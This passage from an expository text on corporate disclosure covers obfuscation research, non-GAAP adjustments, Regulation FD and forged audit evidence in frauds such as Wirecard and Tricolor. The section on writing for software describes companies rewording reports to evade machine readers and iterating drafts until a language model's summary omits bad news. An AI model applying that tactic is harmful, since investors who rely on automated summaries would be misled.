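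Li found no sign that managers fooled investors, if that was their aim. Readability didn't predict share returns over the next four years, so investors either saw through the difficult language or got the facts elsewhere. Li called the benefit to managers of writing this way a puzzle.

### Hard writing or a hard subject

A high Fog index can mean that a manager is hiding something or explaining something difficult. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate these two causes using earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which managers present results and answer analysts' questions. Analysts have little reason to obscure anything, so the complexity of their questions indicates how complex the subject is.

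Suppose a manager's language scores 15 for complexity, when the analysts' language and the nature of the business predict a score of 12. The method treats 12 points as information and the other three as obfuscation. Across 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011, a higher information score was associated with a smaller gap between what managers and investors knew, and a higher obfuscation score with a larger one. According to a summary by Arnold (2018), obfuscation reduced liquidity, meaning how easily investors can trade the shares without moving the price, by as much as 12% for a typical company. Even at companies that were doing badly, the complexity usually included both information and obfuscation.

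The word "obfuscation" implies a motive that the method can't observe, since the extra complexity could come from a long-winded chief financial officer. *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity* (Bushee and Huang, 2024) partly addresses this by comparing each company with itself over time, so an executive who is always long-winded wouldn't explain the results. In almost 30,000 calls from 2006 to 2016, more obfuscation than usual predicted weaker earnings growth the following year, and more informative complexity predicted stronger growth.

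Investors noticed the obfuscation quickly. Share prices fell within three days of the call and didn't fall further afterward, so the skeptical inference worked well here. Investors were slower to recognize informative complexity as a good sign, and share prices rose only after analysts published their reports. However, Bushee and Huang found that obfuscation made analysts' forecasts less accurate and increased disagreement among them, so investors could tell that something was wrong but not what it was.

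Two studies complicate the case for plain English. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) found that precise technical language helps experts exchange information on earnings calls. *Formal and Informal Language in Earnings Conference Calls* found that informal language came before lower earnings and bad surprises. A manager can use short, simple words and still tell analysts almost nothing, as in "we hit a few bumps."

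### Small edits to long reports

Companies usually write their annual report by updating last year's, so bad news may first appear as a few new words in a document tens of thousands of words long. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that such changes predict lower share prices, lower profits and bankruptcies.

One of their examples is Baxter, a medical products company whose Colleague pump delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream. In its 2008 report, Baxter said it might have to take additional charges related to the pump in the future. In the 2009 report, it described these possible charges as "substantial" and added "including significant asset impairments". It also mentioned the pump nearly three times as often as the year before, and mentioned the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, 71% more often.

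Baxter's share price didn't react when the company filed this report on February 23, 2010. In late April, the New York Times reported that the agency was tightening its rules for such pumps, and in early May it reported that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The share price fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles.

Cohen and colleagues measured changes like these in all annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014. One of their measures, the Jaccard similarity, is the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. The 2008 sentence about Baxter's pump has 15 different words, and the 2009 version has the same 15 plus five new ones, so the similarity is 15/20, or 0.75.

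An investor who bought shares in the companies that changed their reports least and bet against those that changed them most would have earned up to 7% a year, after adjusting for risk. The return was more than 22% a year for changes to the risk factors section alone, but that was the most profitable section, so 7% is a better guide to the general effect. About 86% of the changes made the report more negative, and the few positive ones predicted higher share prices.

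On average, share prices didn't move when the reports came out. Prices react quickly to obfuscation on earnings calls, probably because an analyst can hear a manager being evasive but can't spot a small edit by reading only this year's report. Companies print last year's sales figure next to this year's, but not last year's wording. The later price changes were smaller when more investors downloaded the current report together with last year's.

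It is harder to say whether companies make these edits quietly to deceive anyone. Fear of lawsuits gives them an innocent reason to add a warning as soon as a problem looks possible. Baxter told investors about the risk two months before the newspaper did. Still, a company that wanted legal protection without a fall in its share price would do much the same.

### Boilerplate and length

The edits are hard to spot partly because the reports are long and repetitive. Cohen and colleagues found that the average annual report in 2014 was about six times as long as in 1995. They cite a finding that investors download the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times immediately after it appears, although many people get it from other services.

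Much of the extra text is boilerplate, standard wording that could appear in almost any company's report. For example, "We may face increased competition" is always true, so it gives investors no information, but a company can point to it in court if competition does increase. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found in 2007 that companies update their warnings more when the risk of lawsuits rises but leave the old warnings in place when the risk falls, so warnings accumulate.

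Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that new regulatory requirements explained most of the growth in the length of annual reports from 1996 to 2013. They used software to sort the text into 150 topics, and three accounted for virtually all of the increase: risk factors, internal controls, and the valuation of assets at current market prices. Shareholders seem to have received much of the trivial information that the Supreme Court feared in *Basic*.

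In its plain English rules of 1998, the SEC asked for short sentences, everyday words and the active voice in the main parts of a prospectus, the document a company gives investors when it sells securities. Annual reports became somewhat easier to read for a few years after 1999, but by 2003 they were harder to read than before the rules. Loughran and McDonald think the SEC should worry less about style and encourage managers to write less.

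### Adding up to the truth

An experiment can show whether people choose complexity to mislead, because the experimenter knows how complex the facts are. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) changed their earlier guessing game so that the sender had to report the secret number and could choose only how complicated to make the report. The sender could give the number itself or a string of up to 20 numbers that added up to it, which the receiver had a minute to add up. For example, a sender with a 3 could send "7, −4, 9, −10, 1".

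Senders used complex reports more than half of the time, and this benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing the reports. If receivers had been fully skeptical, they would have treated any long string as a sign of a low number, and complexity would have unraveled just as silence does in the classic model. Jin and colleagues suggest that receivers may not have realized that senders were using complexity strategically, or may have been too confident in their own arithmetic.

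These senders were required to disclose truthfully, but that didn't solve the problem. Investors have better tools than the players did, including calculators and paid analysts, but an annual report is much harder to analyze than 20 numbers.

### Writing for software

Software now does much of the reading of company reports. Automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Many of these programs once judged a report's tone by counting words from a list of negative terms, which gave companies a reason to avoid those words.

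*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies obscured bad news by changing their wording for machine readers. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald had published a list of words that are negative in finance, because older lists counted neutral terms such as "tax" and "cost" as negative. After it was published, companies with more machine readers reduced their use of the listed words. The paper also studied the 2018 release of BERT, a language model that takes a word's context into account, and again attributed a fall in measured negativity to machine readership.

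A company that replaces "loss" with "shortfall" makes the software's score less accurate but hides nothing from a person, and a modern language model would understand either word. In *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev had GPT-3.5 summarize companies' reports and earnings calls. The summaries were much shorter than the originals and had a stronger tone, so negative reports became more negative. They also explained the share price reaction better than the full text did. Share prices reflected information less efficiently at companies with more "bloat", meaning text that the model could cut.

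Current models can also compare two years' reports in seconds, which should make unannounced edits less effective. But companies can use the same models to write. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024, language models had written or substantially edited up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases. A company could have a model summarize a draft, see which bad news appears in the summary, and rewrite the draft until the summary omits it. Investors who use a different model, or who ask specific questions instead of requesting a summary, would be harder to fool.

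### Turning a loss into a profit

A company can also report bad news but give more prominence to a better number. American companies must prepare their accounts under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), but they can also report non-GAAP measures, which are performance figures they define themselves, usually by leaving out some of the costs that GAAP includes. Common names are "adjusted profit" and "adjusted EBITDA", where EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization.

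Suppose a software company has the following results, in millions of dollars:

| | GAAP | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 500 | 500 |
| Cost of providing the service | −310 | −310 |
| Marketing and administration | −110 | −110 |
| Shares given to employees as pay | −45 | left out |
| Restructuring | −30 | left out |
| Amortization of acquired businesses | −25 | left out |
| Operating profit or loss | −20 | 80 |

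The company lost $20 million but can announce an adjusted profit of $80 million. Every number in the table is true, and the company can argue for each adjustment. Paying employees in shares uses no cash. Restructuring, such as closing an office, may happen only once. Amortization spreads the cost of past acquisitions over several years, and the company has already paid for them.

Each one also has an argument against it. Without the shares, employees would want $45 million more in cash, and the new shares leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Some companies restructure every year. A company that grows by buying others will have to keep buying them to keep growing.

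Suppose restructuring really is a one-off cost, while the other two costs continue. If nothing else changes, the company will make an operating profit of $10 million next year. As forecasts of that profit, the GAAP figure was $30 million too low and the adjusted figure was $70 million too high.

The office-rental company WeWork lost roughly $900 million in 2017, but when it sold bonds the next year, it reported a "community adjusted EBITDA" of $233 million, which left out much of its spending on marketing, administration, and the development and design of its offices.

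According to the research firm Audit Analytics, 97% of S&P 500 companies used at least one of these measures in 2017, up from 59% in 1996, and the average number of different measures in a filing rose from about two to more than seven.

Managers can also choose what to compare their results with. In a 2000 paper, Catherine Schrand and Beverly Walther found that companies were more likely to remind investors of a one-off gain in last year's earnings than of a one-off loss. If a company earned $100 million last year, including $20 million from selling a building, and earns $90 million this year, excluding the gain turns a $10 million fall into a $10 million rise. That exclusion is reasonable, but excluding gains more often than losses biases the comparisons in companies' favor.

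### Do the excluded costs come back?

*The Predictive Value of Expenses Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings* (Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman, 2003) found that companies that excluded more costs from adjusted earnings, then usually called "pro forma" earnings, went on to generate less cash. Restructuring charges and similar special items predicted little of this. The main predictor was the other excluded costs, which would include the share-based pay and amortization in the example. Investors didn't fully allow for this, and betting against companies with large exclusions would have earned high returns over the following years.

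Other researchers have found that adjusted figures inform investors. Nilabhra Bhattacharya and colleagues (2003) studied 1,149 press releases from 1998 to 2000 and found that adjusted earnings were more persistent than GAAP operating earnings, and that investors responded to them more. Edith Leung and David Veenman (2018) studied companies with GAAP losses, where we might expect the worst abuses. They found that these companies' adjusted earnings predicted future performance well, and that those that reported an adjusted profit did better afterward than the rest.

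Both sets of findings can be right. Adjusted earnings may predict future performance better than GAAP earnings because they exclude some costs that really are unusual, and still be too optimistic because they also exclude some ordinary ones. The evidence from companies with losses is a good reason not to assume every adjusted profit is meant to mislead. But it describes the average company, so it is little help to an investor judging one that has excluded "one-off" costs for six years in a row.

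The measures also differ between studies. Doyle and colleagues used earnings figures from a database of analysts' forecasts, so analysts, not managers, chose some of the exclusions they studied. Their data also predate 2003, when the main American rules took effect.

### What the SEC requires

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress told the SEC to regulate these measures. The resulting rule, Regulation G, applies whenever a company that files reports with the SEC makes a non-GAAP measure public, including in a speech or on an earnings call. The measure must not be misleading, and the company must also give the most comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation, a table like the one above showing how to get from one figure to the other.

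A separate rule requires SEC filings and earnings releases to present the GAAP figure at least as prominently as the adjusted one. The software company couldn't put "Adjusted profit reaches $80 million" in its headline and leave the $20 million loss for the sixth paragraph. In its formal filings, a company also can't exclude a cost from a performance measure by calling it non-recurring if it had a similar cost in the past two years or is reasonably likely to have one in the next two.

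Regulation G makes the figure much easier to check, because a skeptical reader can use the reconciliation to undo any adjustment. The equal-prominence rule protects people who would otherwise read only the headline.

The SEC's staff explains how it applies these rules in a set of published questions and answers, which it tightened in May 2016 and revised in December 2022. According to this guidance:

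- Leaving out normal, recurring cash costs of running the business can be misleading. A cost can count as recurring even if it comes at irregular intervals.
- Removing one-off losses while keeping one-off gains from the same period can be misleading too.
- A company shouldn't invent its own accounting, for example by counting a three-year subscription as sales on the day it sends the bill.
- Calling adjusted results a "record" without describing the GAAP results just as prominently breaks the equal-prominence rule.
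- Some measures are so misleading that no amount of explanation can fix them.

The guidance is the staff's view and isn't legally binding, but companies that ignore it can expect a letter from the SEC. Companies can also dispute what counts as "normal", because the staff judges that by the company's own business and strategy. A restaurant chain that opens 50 locations a year would struggle to call the cost of opening them abnormal, while one that opens its first in a decade might not.

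The rules seem to have helped. Kalin Kolev, Carol Marquardt and Sarah McVay found in 2008 that the costs companies excluded from adjusted earnings were less likely to recur after the SEC intervened. Companies that stopped publishing adjusted earnings had previously excluded more recurring costs. But the costs that companies labeled as special items became more likely to recur, which suggests that managers had moved some ordinary expenses into that category.

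In 2018, the security company ADT paid a $100,000 penalty for giving its adjusted figures more prominence than its GAAP results, a small sum for a company with more than $4 billion in annual sales. The technology company DXC paid $8 million in 2023 after the SEC found that it had wrongly classified tens of millions of dollars of expenses as costs of mergers and similar deals, which overstated its adjusted profit. Readers could not have detected this from DXC's reconciliation to GAAP, because the excluded costs were mislabeled.

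From financial years starting in 2027, a standard called IFRS 18 will require companies that follow international accounting standards to explain and reconcile many of their self-defined profit measures in a note to the accounts. This will be a stricter test because auditors check that note, whereas they don't check American earnings releases.

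## What happened when telling favored analysts first was banned?

In October 2000 the United States banned companies from telling favored analysts first, so they had to choose between telling everyone and telling no one. Many began to publish forecasts, but roughly half of those that had relied most on private guidance stopped giving guidance altogether. Their choice tests premise 2 (disclosure is free), because a public forecast also reaches rivals. Private meetings between managers and investors continued and still seem to help the investors who attend.

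### How private guidance worked

Suppose analysts expect earnings of $1.00 a share, but a company's finance chief knows the figure will be $0.80. She calls a few analysts and suggests their sales estimates look high. They lower their forecasts and tell their clients, who sell before other investors hear anything. Telling favored analysts or investors before the public is called selective disclosure.

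Private calls gave companies some influence over analysts, because an analyst who depended on them had a reason to write favorable reports. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), which introduced the ban, cites reports that companies shut critical analysts out of calls and meetings. Private guidance also kept some information from rivals. *Private earnings guidance and its implications for disclosure regulation* (Wang, 2007) found that companies were more likely to give such guidance if they had higher proprietary costs, and if their earnings helped to predict other companies' earnings.

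Insider trading law rarely applied when companies told favored analysts first. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an analyst who received inside information was liable only if the insider breached a duty by passing it on, which generally meant doing so for personal benefit. A finance chief managing expectations for her company could say she gained nothing herself.

The SEC saw little economic difference between selective disclosure and insider trading, since in both cases people profited from access to insiders rather than from skill or hard work. It also argued that companies no longer needed analysts to spread their news, because they could use the internet. Nearly 6,000 people and organizations wrote to the agency about its proposal. Most were individual investors, and many were surprised that selective disclosure was legal.

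### What the rule requires

Regulation Fair Disclosure, or Reg FD, applies when a company gives material nonpublic information to people who are likely to trade on it or to advise others who do. These people include brokers and their analysts, investment advisers, fund managers, and shareholders who might foreseeably trade. The rule covers disclosures by directors, executives, investor relations staff, and anyone else at the company who regularly talks to investors or market professionals.

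A hint can count as disclosure. An executive who privately tells an analyst that earnings will be above, below or even in line with analysts' forecasts has probably broken the rule. SEC staff guidance does let a company privately confirm its own public forecast if the confirmation adds nothing material. A listener learns little from a confirmation the next day, but learns from one given two months later that nothing has gone wrong since.

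Companies can also give analysts details that aren't material by themselves. A skilled analyst may combine them into a "mosaic" that is material, and the SEC didn't want to discourage that kind of work.

The deadline for telling the public depends on whether the selective disclosure was intentional, meaning that the speaker knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was material and nonpublic. After an accidental leak, the company must announce the news as soon as reasonably practicable. The final deadline is 24 hours after a senior official recognizes the leak, or the next opening of the New York Stock Exchange if that is later.

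| What the finance chief does | What Reg FD requires |
|---|---|
| Deliberately tells a fund manager that sales are falling | A public announcement at the same time |
| Lets it slip by accident and realizes at noon on Tuesday | A public announcement by noon on Wednesday |
| Lets it slip by accident and realizes on Friday evening | A public announcement by the time trading opens on Monday |
| Tells a bank that has agreed to keep it confidential | Nothing |
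| Tells a newspaper | Nothing |

The company can make the announcement in a Form 8-K, a widely distributed press release, or a conference call that the public knows about and can join.

The rule exempts disclosures to people who agree to confidentiality, disclosures to lawyers, bankers and accountants who owe the company a duty of trust, and most communications connected with a registered sale of securities. The original version also exempted disclosures to credit-rating agencies, but that exemption no longer appears in the eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, the government's online text of the current rule. The rule doesn't cover foreign companies. Only the SEC can enforce it, because a violation doesn't by itself give investors grounds to sue under Rule 10b-5.

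### Tell everyone or tell no one

The SEC expected companies to say publicly what they had been saying privately. Critics predicted a "chilling effect", in which companies would be so unsure what was material that they would stop talking to analysts.

Depending on their size, proprietary costs could lead a company to respond to the ban by publishing a forecast or by going silent. Suppose private guidance adds $8 million to a company's value and costs it $1 million, because rivals learn little from it. A public forecast would add $10 million, but rivals could use all of it. If that did $5 million of harm, the company would gain $7 million from private guidance and $5 million from a public forecast, so a ban on private guidance would lead it to publish. If the harm were $12 million, publishing would lose the company $2 million, so it would respond to the ban by going silent, and investors would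 know less than before.

Wang found both responses. About half of the companies that had relied more on private guidance went silent, and the quality of the information available about them deteriorated significantly. Those that switched to public guidance mostly avoided this. The companies that went silent tended to have higher proprietary costs, as in the example. They also tended to have a smaller information gap between managers and investors, so they probably had less to gain from a public forecast.

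These results are hard to explain with Dye's model, in which a silent manager may have no forecast. Analysts who had received a company's private guidance in 1999 knew that its managers made forecasts, and they had little reason to think this had changed by 2001. Costly disclosure is a better explanation for this silence.

### Small companies lost their analysts

Companies published more overall after the ban. *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* (Gomes, Gorton and Madureira, 2004) describes a consensus on this among early studies. One of them, *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2003), also found no significant change in how accurate analysts' forecasts were or how much they differed from one another.

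In Gomes and colleagues' data, the share of company-quarters with at least one public forecast rose from 14.9% to 30.6%. This increase is less impressive than it looks, because most of the new forecasts came out with an earnings report, when investors were already receiving plenty of news. They learn more from a forecast issued late in the quarter, when the manager has a good idea of the result.

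The next table gives their results for American companies from 1998 to 2002, by company size. A late forecast is one that a company issued between 15 days before the end of the quarter and two days before its earnings report.

| Company size | Change in number of analysts' forecasts | Quarters with a late company forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fifth | +7% | Rose from 10.1% to 18.1% |
| Next 30% | −5% | Rose from 9.6% to 14.6% |
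| Smallest half | −17% | No significant change |

Small companies lost analysts and did not make up for the loss by publishing more themselves. At least one analyst forecast a small company's earnings in about 65% of quarters before the rule and about 50% after it. The remaining forecasts for small companies became less accurate, while those for big companies became more accurate.

Gomes and colleagues also found that the cost of capital, the return that investors demand for holding a company's shares, rose for small companies. It rose significantly for those that lost all their analysts, but not for those that had never had any. The comparison is useful because companies without analysts had probably not been giving private guidance, so the ban took nothing from them. Companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, also suffered more, perhaps because a complicated business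 is difficult to explain in a press release.

It is uncertain how much of this Reg FD caused, because the rule took effect during the collapse in technology shares, shortly before the 2001 recession. Brokers that needed to save money would probably have stopped covering small companies anyway. Share prices also moved more sharply on earnings news after the rule, as its critics had predicted, but about three-quarters of that increase disappeared when Gomes and colleagues controlled for the market volatility that investors expected.

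### Did the favored few lose their advantage?

Analysts' reports became less valuable. *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (Gintschel and Markov, 2002) found that analysts' forecasts and recommendations moved share prices 32% less in the year after the rule than in the year before. The drop varied with broker and company characteristics linked to earlier selective disclosure, a pattern the market crash does not easily explain.

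Trading costs also suggest that investors' access to information became more equal. Dealers charge more to trade when they fear that the other side knows something they don't. *The Impact of Regulation Fair Disclosure* (Eleswarapu, Thompson and Venkataraman, 2003) found that this extra charge fell around earnings announcements, especially for smaller and less actively traded shares.

The two sets of results for small companies are compatible, even though companies seem to do badly in one and well in the other. If a small company stops talking to its only analyst, everybody knows less and nobody has an advantage. However, *The Impact of Regulation Fair Disclosure* also found that the total flow of information hadn't changed, which conflicts with the more pessimistic findings about small companies.

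Bailey, Li and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation fair disclosure and earnings information*, found that analysts' forecasts differed more after Reg FD, and that investors' disagreements led to more trading around earnings reports. Analysts had probably agreed more before the rule because the same finance chief was correcting all their forecasts. Bailey and colleagues found no significant change in price swings after allowing for the stock exchanges' switch from fractions of a dollar to cents at about the same time. Some of the drop in price swings found in other studies may therefore have had nothing to do with Reg FD.

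### Private meetings continued

Reg FD bans sharing material information in private, but it allows private meetings. *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that the average investor relations officer takes part in more than 230 of these meetings a year. In a 2015 survey, analysts said private communication with managers was more useful for their forecasts than their own primary research.

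David Solomon and Eugene Soltes (2015) studied confidential company records and found that investors made better-informed trades when they met privately with management. This may be legal, since an investor can learn a lot from immaterial details and from how a manager reacts to a question. Skilled investors may also ask for more meetings, in which case the meetings explain less of their success. Researchers can't easily settle this, because companies worried about the legal risk haven't let them analyze what managers said.

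Managers have a legal reason to be more optimistic in these meetings than in public. An optimistic public forecast that proves wrong can lead to a class action, but Ali and colleagues point out that a private remark reaches too few people to support one. An investor who sued over a private remark would also have to argue that it was material, and so might be admitting to insider trading.

### How a lost case brought the leaks back

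The SEC settled its first six cases under the rule, so no judge had to decide what the rule meant until the agency sued the software company Siebel Systems. Siebel had been gloomy about its business in public, but its finance chief, Kenneth Goldman, sounded more positive in a meeting with the fund manager Alliance Capital and at an invitation-only dinner hosted by Morgan Stanley. Two Alliance managers who had attended the meeting immediately ordered 114,200 shares. A Morgan Stanley salesman told a client that "the body language was positive". The share price rose by 8%.

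In September 2005, a federal judge dismissed the case. He found that Goldman's private remarks were equivalent in substance to what Siebel had already said publicly. He held that the rule doesn't stop executives from giving positive or negative impressions based on public information. A jump in the share price is relevant to whether a remark was material, but can't by itself prove that it was. The SEC didn't bring another case under the rule until 2009.

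Ali and colleagues used the ruling to test whether enforcement mattered. They compared how much the shares of 3,065 companies moved around analysts' reports in the year before the ruling and the year after. The average daily movement linked to these reports rose by 0.09 percentage points, about an eighth of the 0.76 points associated with companies' own public announcements. The increase was larger when the analyst mentioned a recent meeting with management, and it faded after the SEC resumed enforcement in 2009.

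This is a cleaner test than the rule's introduction, because the rule's text stayed the same and no market crash coincided with the change. Foreign companies with American-traded shares, which are exempt from the rule, showed no significant increase. The evidence is indirect, since nobody could observe the leaks. But if Ali and colleagues are right, the ruling returned selective disclosure to roughly its level before Reg FD.

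The SEC later won a settlement from AT&T over conduct much closer to old-fashioned private guidance. In early 2016, AT&T's smartphone sales were weaker than expected, and its revenue was going to fall short of analysts' forecasts. According to the SEC, three investor relations executives called analysts at about 20 firms and gave them internal sales data. The analysts cut their forecasts, and AT&T's revenue then came in slightly above the new average. In September 2022, a judge declined to rule for either side without a trial. AT&T settled that December for $6.25 million, the largest penalty under the rule at the time, without admitting wrongdoing. The penalty was trivial for a company whose quarterly revenue was about $40 billion in 2016.

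The betting company DraftKings paid a $200,000 penalty in 2024 over posts on its chief executive's personal X and LinkedIn accounts. In July 2023, an outside public relations firm used the accounts to say that DraftKings was seeing "really strong growth" in states where it already operated. Companies can announce news on social media only if they have told investors which accounts to watch, and DraftKings hadn't. It had the posts removed quickly but didn't give the information to all investors until it reported earnings a week later.

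The main section of the rule was still in force in July 2026, and the eCFR lists no amendment to it since 2011. Thomson Reuters' *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions* reported that the SEC's plans for that fall included a proposal to reform Regulation S-K, which governs much of what companies put in their filings.

Enforcement of Reg FD may matter more than the rule's text, as it did after the Siebel ruling. Hodgkins writes in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that the SEC now gives fraud priority over technical violations and that its enforcement activity has fallen drastically. A company can break Reg FD without deceiving anyone, so cases like the one against DraftKings are likely to be a low priority. If the SEC also lets companies report every six months instead of every three, investors will wait longer for public figures,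 and a private meeting in the fifth month will be worth more.

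## What happens when the evidence itself is forged?

Forged evidence persuades people as well as real evidence until someone checks it at the source, and in several of the largest frauds nobody did that for years. Premise 1 is that outsiders can check a company's claims, but investors check very little themselves. They rely on an auditor, who relies on documents, so a fraudster needs only to corrupt the auditor or forge the documents.

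### How a bank balance becomes evidence

A company's cash should be one of the easiest figures to verify, because the bank keeps its own record. The auditor asks the bank how much the company has on deposit, and the bank replies to the auditor in a confirmation letter. The auditor compares the letter with the company's books and signs an opinion on the accounts, which the company then publishes.

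A bank's letter confirming a company's cash is better evidence than a statement supplied by the company, because the bank has no obvious reason to lie. But this is true only if the auditor finds the bank's address independently and the company handles neither the request nor the reply. Under American audit rules that took effect in 2025, auditors should confirm cash with whoever holds it or look it up directly in the holder's records.

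The Italian dairy group Parmalat forged a bank letter to support the assets it reported. Its Cayman Islands subsidiary reported €3.95 billion in an account at Bank of America, and the subsidiary's auditor, Grant Thornton, had a letter that seemed to confirm it. In December 2003, the bank said that the letter was forged and the account did not exist. According to press accounts, the forgers scanned the bank's letterhead and ran the result through a fax machine to make it look authentic. Grant Thornton had reportedly sent its request through Parmalat's own mail, which allowed the company to intercept it and write the reply.

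Parmalat's trouble repaying a €150 million bond earlier that month was a public clue, since a company with billions in the bank should have been able to repay it easily.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, said that partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines handled payments in countries where Wirecard had no license, and that a trustee kept the resulting money in Asian bank accounts. By the end of 2019, these accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's total assets. The Financial Times later reported that for three years the auditor, EY, had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard instead of asking the bank in Singapore directly about the money.

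The newspaper had been publishing evidence of false accounting since January 2019, some of it from documents that a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office had supplied. In February 2019, the German financial regulator, BaFin, banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. In April, it filed a criminal complaint accusing short sellers and two of the newspaper's journalists of market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the investigation of the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard collapsed.

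BaFin's suspicion had some basis, since a short seller can profit from a false rumor. But its ban restrained short sellers, the kind of opponents who, as Milgrom and Roberts argued, can make up for investors' lack of skepticism. Investors could also take the ban as a sign that the regulator trusted the accounts.

In October 2019, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, for a special audit. On April 22, 2020, Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulated accounts. In its report, published six days later, KPMG said that it couldn't confirm that most of the partner business from 2016 to 2018 had existed, and that it lacked adequate proof of about €1 billion in cash. KPMG's failure to prove fraud didn't establish that the money was there, and the share price fell by about a quarter.

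EY then insisted on obtaining better evidence itself. In June 2020, two Philippine banks said that the documents describing Wirecard's accounts with them were false, and EY refused to approve the company's 2019 financial statements. Wirecard admitted that the €1.9 billion probably didn't exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency.

The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other former managers began in Munich in December 2022. Braun says that the partner business was real and that a group around Jan Marsalek, a former board member, stole its profits without his knowledge. Marsalek is still a fugitive, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München*. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbetrug* reports that in September 2026 the presiding judge called Braun's account speculation and said that extensive investigation had produced no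 sign that the partner business existed. Oliver Bellenhaus, one of Braun's co-defendants, has confirmed the main accusations.

These remarks came before the verdict, which the court plans to announce on January 14, 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings, according to LKZ's *Wirecard* (2026). Finextra's *Wirecard executives landed with 140 million damages bill in civil suit* reports that a court in a separate civil case ordered Braun and two other former executives to pay €140 million plus interest. That case concerned a loan and a bond purchase involving business partners in Asia, so it doesn't settle the criminal charges.

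### Genuine documents can mislead too

Enron, an energy trading company, hid its debts mostly with real contracts between real entities. Accounting rules allowed a company to leave an entity off its balance sheet if an independent investor supplied at least 3% of the entity's capital and stood to lose it. One entity, Chewco, had capital of about $383 million, so it needed about $11.5 million from outsiders. Nearly all of that came from Barclays, but under a side agreement Enron provided $6.6 million in cash as security. Outsiders therefore had less than $5 million at risk, so Chewco's debts belonged on Enron's balance sheet.

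Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, said it had never seen the side agreement. If so, checking every document it had would not have revealed the problem. Milgrom's point about premise 3 applies here, since it is hard to confirm that nothing has been left out.

Other entities promised to cover Enron's losses on its investments, but their own assets were largely claims on Enron shares. When the investments and the shares fell together, the entities couldn't pay. A committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, found in 2002 that these arrangements had inflated reported earnings by almost $1 billion in just over a year.

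Two American bankruptcies in September 2025 involved the simpler trick of promising the same asset to several lenders. First Brands sold car parts and borrowed against its customers' unpaid invoices. Tricolor sold used cars to people with poor credit and borrowed against their car loans. If a company pledges the same genuine car loan to two banks, each bank can confirm that the borrower exists and owes the money. The banks would have to compare their records to detect the fraud.

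By August 2025, Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion, according to *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office in Manhattan. The company allegedly double-pledged loans and altered its data to make nearly worthless ones look acceptable. In a secretly recorded call, its founder, Daniel Chu, worried that an auditor might tell the company to "pull this up on your screen." A prepared spreadsheet is much easier to falsify than a live system that the auditor can search.

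The same office makes broader allegations in *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*. Staff allegedly invented some invoices, inflated others and kept "bridge" files that set the true accounts beside the false ones. The company's founder, Patrick James, allegedly also borrowed through entities he owned and disguised the money as customer payments. When First Brands tried to refinance in 2025, it couldn't supply the financial information that potential lenders wanted, and it went bankrupt with $12 million in cash and more than $9 billion in liabilities. Skepticism protected those potential lenders, but others had already advanced billions.

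Several executives have pleaded guilty, so some of this is no longer just an allegation. At Tricolor, they include the former finance chief, another finance executive and, according to Law360's *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*, the former chief operating officer. Chu is contesting the case. Law360's *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count* reports that a judge refused to dismiss the most serious charge against him, but that ruling doesn't decide whether he is guilty.

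First Brands executive Peter Brumbergs pleaded guilty in January 2026. Patrick James and his brother Edward pleaded not guilty in February, when a judge set their trial for July 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Founder James Pleads Not Guilty to Fraud* (2026). The claim that the brothers directed the fraud is an accusation unless a court finds otherwise. In August, a bankruptcy judge rejected the company's plan to pay some creditors from the proceeds of future lawsuits and ordered its liquidation, according to Law360's *First Brands Judge Rejects Ch. 11 Plan, Turns Case To Ch. 7*.

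### How much lying can disclosure survive?

In theory, disclosure can remain informative even when companies can lie, as long as investors know that lying is limited or has a downside for the company. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) models a sender who can say anything but faces a greater downside from bigger lies, such as the effort of forging documents or the risk of prison.

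Suppose firms' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100 million, and no firm can claim more than $100 million. Exaggerating by $1 million costs a firm $100,000, and the cost rises with the square of the exaggeration, so exaggerating by $5 million costs $2.5 million. In equilibrium, most firms exaggerate by about $5 million, and investors subtract that amount from their claims. A firm worth $40 million claims $45 million, and investors price it at $40 million.

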